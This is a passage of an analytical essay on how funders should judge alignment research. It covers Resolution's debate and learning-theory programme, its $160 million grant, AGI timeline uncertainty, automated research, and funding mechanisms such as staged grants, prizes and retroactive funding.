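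This is much closer to the dated intermediate results that the laboratory's funder wanted. The narrow promise of more secure software also has good precedent. In an earlier American programme, software verified in this way withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter. But Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the current programme ends in late 2027. She compares the programme's most ambitious form with Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of databases, on which a whole industry grew. That comparison is weaker support, because Codd's theory is another famous success chosen after everyone knew how it had turned out.

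In March 2026, UK AISI told researchers in *Our priority research areas* to expect a new round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. In June, several members of the team that had run the fund had announced that they were starting their own organisation, but this may be unrelated.

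### The case for Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, warned in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that alignment research was "not happening fast enough" to keep up with AI. In June 2026 he and colleagues from UK AISI founded Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They wanted $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if they could show that the approach worked. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Sequent would become Resolution because they had discovered a start-up with the same name.

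Resolution argues for its work in all four of the ways that the laboratory's director could have argued for hers.

Resolution's most specific promise concerns debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the flaws in their answers. Resolution wants to prove that training a system this way would make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough data and training time. It would then try to match the proof's conditions as closely as possible in real training. The founders point out that even if a debate has a safe equilibrium, a state in which no debater would gain by changing strategy, ordinary training may never reach it. They also don't expect to prove their guarantees for neural networks, the systems companies actually train. So even if the mathematics succeeds, much of the promise would still depend on experiments.

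The founders also expect a better understanding of deep learning to improve alignment, perhaps through changes to the later stages of training. This is mainly a promise that the understanding will be useful, though they suggest where it might be applied. They are vaguer about agent foundations. They expect somebody to apply its deeper ideas to existing language models, but they don't say which ideas or how.

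Funders can also consider the founders' records. Irving helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training chatbots. This is some evidence that he can get a method adopted, which is what a theoretical programme most needs. But Ngo's criticism applies here, since people still disagree about whether that method did more for safety or for chatbot sales. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment, which shows commitment but not success. The more relevant part of his record is that Timaeus has applied its theory to models with billions of parameters.

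Resolution concedes that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train the largest models. It offers this as a reason to create a bigger organisation with more engineers, computing power and contact between fields. But the theories may simply not apply to large models, in which case more engineers would only discover this sooner. To choose between these explanations, a funder could ask for an example of a small group that had a result that should have worked on a large model but lacked the staff or computers to try it. The founders' main example is their own collaboration, in which Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in training and UK AISI's work on debate might show what to aim for. That is a plausible reason to work together, but the founders present it as a hope.

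Resolution says openly that all its bets could fail. If they do, it intends to publish evidence that alignment is hard, and it has stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell". Such a failure could be informative, as a negative experimental result can be, but a group can also fail because it chose a bad method, ran out of time or hired the wrong people. A theorem that debate can't work under certain conditions would be a real finding, and much stronger evidence than five years without a theorem. The funder should agree with Resolution beforehand on which of these outcomes it would count as a result.

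### What followed

Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The maximum is 320 times what the same funder gave MIRI in 2016 after a long review of its research. Resolution receives a base of $108 million, some of which it will pass on to other researchers, and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

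These conditions make the grant staged, but unusually, the stages depend on hiring. Successful hiring shows that Resolution can spend the money, but it is little evidence of whether debate works or whether anyone will use the theory. A group could meet both conditions even if all its research was failing. Coefficient Giving may well have other ways of checking progress, and it would be hard to set a fair scientific milestone for an organisation that hadn't yet chosen all its research directors. A stronger scientific test may come later, because Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several funders once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research.

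In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed Resolution's launch, even though Resolution had described most AI companies' alignment methods as reactive. He thought better methods were urgent because AI systems may soon do much of the work of building their successors, and he valued having an independent group that could raise the alarm. The first readers to comment were mostly favourable too. One asked Resolution to study which goals a powerful AI system should have, since the answer would affect the rest of its research.

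Resolution's own founders warned that alignment has too few experienced researchers to lead new groups, and that Resolution would compete for them. A funder should therefore subtract what these researchers would have achieved elsewhere from Resolution's expected benefits. UK AISI and Timaeus were already paying many of them to do related work. The founders also had no plans to train people who still need close supervision, and worried that this could leave beginners with fewer opportunities.

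### If powerful AI comes first

Coefficient Giving's speed makes more sense if very powerful AI will arrive soon. The deadline argument holds that research on controlling such AI is worth little if it matures after the AI arrives. Resolution thinks superintelligence could come within a few years, and doubts that theory can easily affect the largest models within two or three years. By this reasoning, a funder should prefer a modest method that will be ready next year to a beautiful theory that will take fifteen years.

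Informed estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The DeepMind interpretability team thought it might be only two to five years away. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, down from 2060 a year earlier. When the survey asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, so the answers depend heavily on wording. The capabilities of new models also repeatedly surprised Dalrymple and ARIA. Surprising test scores don't show when superintelligence will arrive, but they are a reason to doubt the most distant dates.

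A funder can account for this disagreement by calculating the chance that a piece of research will be ready before powerful AI arrives. The table shows this chance, assuming that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already.

| Time by which powerful AI is as likely as not | Research takes 8 years | Research takes 4 years | Research takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 40% | 63% |
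| 10 years | 57% | 76% | 87% |
| 20 years | 76% | 87% | 93% |

A funder who is sure of the first row should nearly give up on research that takes eight years. A funder who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely should give that research a 46% chance of being ready in time. On the same assumptions, a project that takes only one year has an 88% chance, so the slow project has to be about twice as valuable as the quick one if both succeed. That standard is demanding, but a deep theory could meet it. Uncertainty about the date therefore undermines the argument for abandoning slow research, but funders still have reason to expect more from it than from quick projects.

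The milder version has a somewhat stronger form. If powerful AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each useful result may matter more than if it came later. A funder who believes this should give extra weight to the first row. Manheim replied that the first powerful systems might be controllable for a decade or more, which would allow more time for research meant for their successors.

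### Could AI finish the research?

The other reply to the deadline argument is that AI systems will shorten the research. The table shows why this appeals most to people who expect powerful AI soon. Cutting eight years of work to two raises the chance of being ready from 16% to 63% in the first row, but only from 76% to 93% in the last.

But faster research can also be a reason to wait. If an AI system will do a year's work in a week by 2028, perhaps nobody should pay people to do that work in 2026. ARIA reasoned this way about its £18 million. Resolution draws the opposite conclusion, because it thinks people have to learn to direct automated researchers and catch their mistakes before the most important work begins. Both can be right about different tasks. It makes sense for funders to postpone work that AI systems will soon do cheaply and reliably, and to pay now for the problems, definitions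 and tests those systems will need.

Much depends on which kinds of research AI can do. Resolution's best example is a conjecture that an AI system helped to disprove in 2026. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Ammann cites a different kind of success, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line package of biological software on its own, a task that would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks.

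In both cases somebody else had defined the task, and there was a good way to check the answer. Mathematicians can go through a proof, and programmers can compare a rebuilt program with the original. Resolution acknowledges that its own work will be messier, with people and machines gradually building a large body of theory and experiments. It suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and says the best human researchers are still much better at this than machines.

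Clark's newsletter describes a test of more ordinary research judgement. Researchers at two Chinese universities wrote 82 tasks they considered straightforward for a person, such as noticing that a set of experiments is incomplete. In one, an AI system is given the records of five failed attempts to tune a model and has to recommend giving up. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68%. The designers looked for tasks that AI systems do poorly, so the score understates what these systems can generally do. It may also be out of date already. In the same issue, Clark reports a score of 13% on the hardest part of a new programming test, then adds that a newer model reached about 30% shortly after he wrote that.

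The most serious difficulty for a theory of alignment may be that good work is hard to tell from bad. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished empirical work from conceptual work, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. People have to judge conceptual work by thinking about the arguments, and experts often disagree. He hoped that automated experiments would come first and help people learn how far to trust AI systems with the rest. A proof about debate is partly conceptual in this sense. A computer can check that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether those assumptions are close enough to how a company trains its models.

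Resolution shares much of this worry. It refers readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, and isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honestly trying to help. Language models make mistakes, and mistakes are hardest to catch in work that depends on taste. Resolution proposes checking ideas by both theory and experiment.

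Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system produces 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad. Then 9 good ideas and 27 bad ones pass, so only a quarter of those that pass are good. If these ideas must also pass a second check that is equally reliable and makes independent mistakes, about 8 good and 8 bad ones remain, so about half are good. Producing 1,000 ideas instead of 100 wouldn't improve either proportion, and would give people ten times as many ideas to examine. The second check helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, for example because both rely on similar models.

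Funders can reasonably expect automation to speed up some theoretical research, mainly where people can check the results. But that is a poor reason to fund a theory whose supporters can't yet say how to recognise a correct answer, because they would get answers faster and still be unable to tell which were correct.

### Who pays for a broken promise?

A funder who remains unsure can choose how to pay as well as what to pay for. With an ordinary project grant, the funder loses its money if the research never finds a use, and the researchers keep their salaries. UK AISI shifts a little of this risk to grantees by paying monthly in arrears, after receiving a report on the agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a month's wages, but a small nonprofit may struggle, so UK AISI sometimes pays in advance. The milestones cover only work done during the grant, so nobody has to return the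 money if the promised use hasn't appeared ten years later.

Some funders back a person and let her choose the projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charitable fund, has often supported independent alignment researchers, who may have no employer to pay them while an idea develops. The best evidence for this approach comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists renewable terms of several years and tolerates early failure. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones who had ordinary government grants. They estimated that the institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as they would have with ordinary grants. The institute's scientists also produced more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones. The institute chose its scientists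 carefully, so selection may explain some of the difference, and citations don't show that anyone used the work. But the result supports giving good researchers freedom if a funder can afford the extra failures.

Staged funding limits the funder's loss, and the vaccine project's arithmetic showed how valuable that can be, but it leaves researchers with a risk they may not control. ARIA offered up to five teams money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million prize, then cancelled it for reasons unrelated to their work. Paying for the preparation was fair because the teams then didn't bear the whole cost of the cancellation. For the same reason, a researcher who leaves a permanent job for a staged grant may reasonably want a longer first stage.

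A funder can also spread its money over several approaches. When the American government paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, it backed candidates based on three technologies. The portfolio succeeded because one technology could fail without the others failing too. By the end of the year, American regulators had authorised two vaccines, both made with messenger RNA, while Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs because it worked poorly in older people.

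Resolution's bets may be less independent than they look. Suppose it has six, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. Now suppose that none can succeed in time unless automated research works, which has a 25% chance, and that each would then have a 40% chance. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 24%. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, so Coefficient Giving might want a few bets elsewhere that don't depend on automation.

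When a funder offers a prize, the entrants bear the risk. In early 2022 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including small sums for honourable mentions. About 140 proposals earned nothing, so the people who wrote them did that work unpaid. The judges could decide quickly because they rewarded promising ideas without waiting to see whether any of the methods worked on a powerful system.

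Governments and the Gates Foundation tied payment more closely to use when they launched a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009. It paid manufacturers extra for each dose of a suitable pneumococcal vaccine they supplied to poor countries. The companies had to develop the vaccines and build the factories first, and the scheme helped bring the vaccines to many millions of children. But suitable vaccines were already close to completion, so although the scheme is good evidence that a promised payment can help finish a product, it is weak evidence that one would persuade anybody to begin the research.

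Retroactive funding relies least on promises, because the funder pays only after the work has proved useful. Its supporters argue that people can agree more easily on what has helped than on what will help. Optimism, a blockchain network, has tried it on a large scale. In early 2024 it divided 30 million of its digital tokens among 501 projects that had already benefited its users. Most of that work was software and teaching that people could judge within a few years, and the recipients had supported themselves in other ways until they were paid.

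Paying for research only after it proves useful suits cheap projects that finish soon. It is harder to use for a distant promise, mainly because investors must fund the work and bear the risk until then. Suppose a theorist needs £1 million now and has a 5% chance of producing something useful, but nobody will know for 15 years. An investor who wants an average return of 7% a year would need a payment of about £55 million if the theory succeeds. The investor also has to estimate the theory's chances before there is any evidence of use, so the funder is paying somebody else to take on the original problem. In 2023 the funding site Manifund ran a small trial in which investors bought shares in forecasting projects and hoped that a later funder would buy them.

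The investor also has to trust that the funder will still be there. In November 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large supporter of research on AI risk, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, leaving researchers waiting for grants it had promised. Alignment adds a problem that vaccines don't have. The inventor of a theory that prevents a catastrophe will have trouble proving that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and there may be nobody left to pay if it happens anyway.
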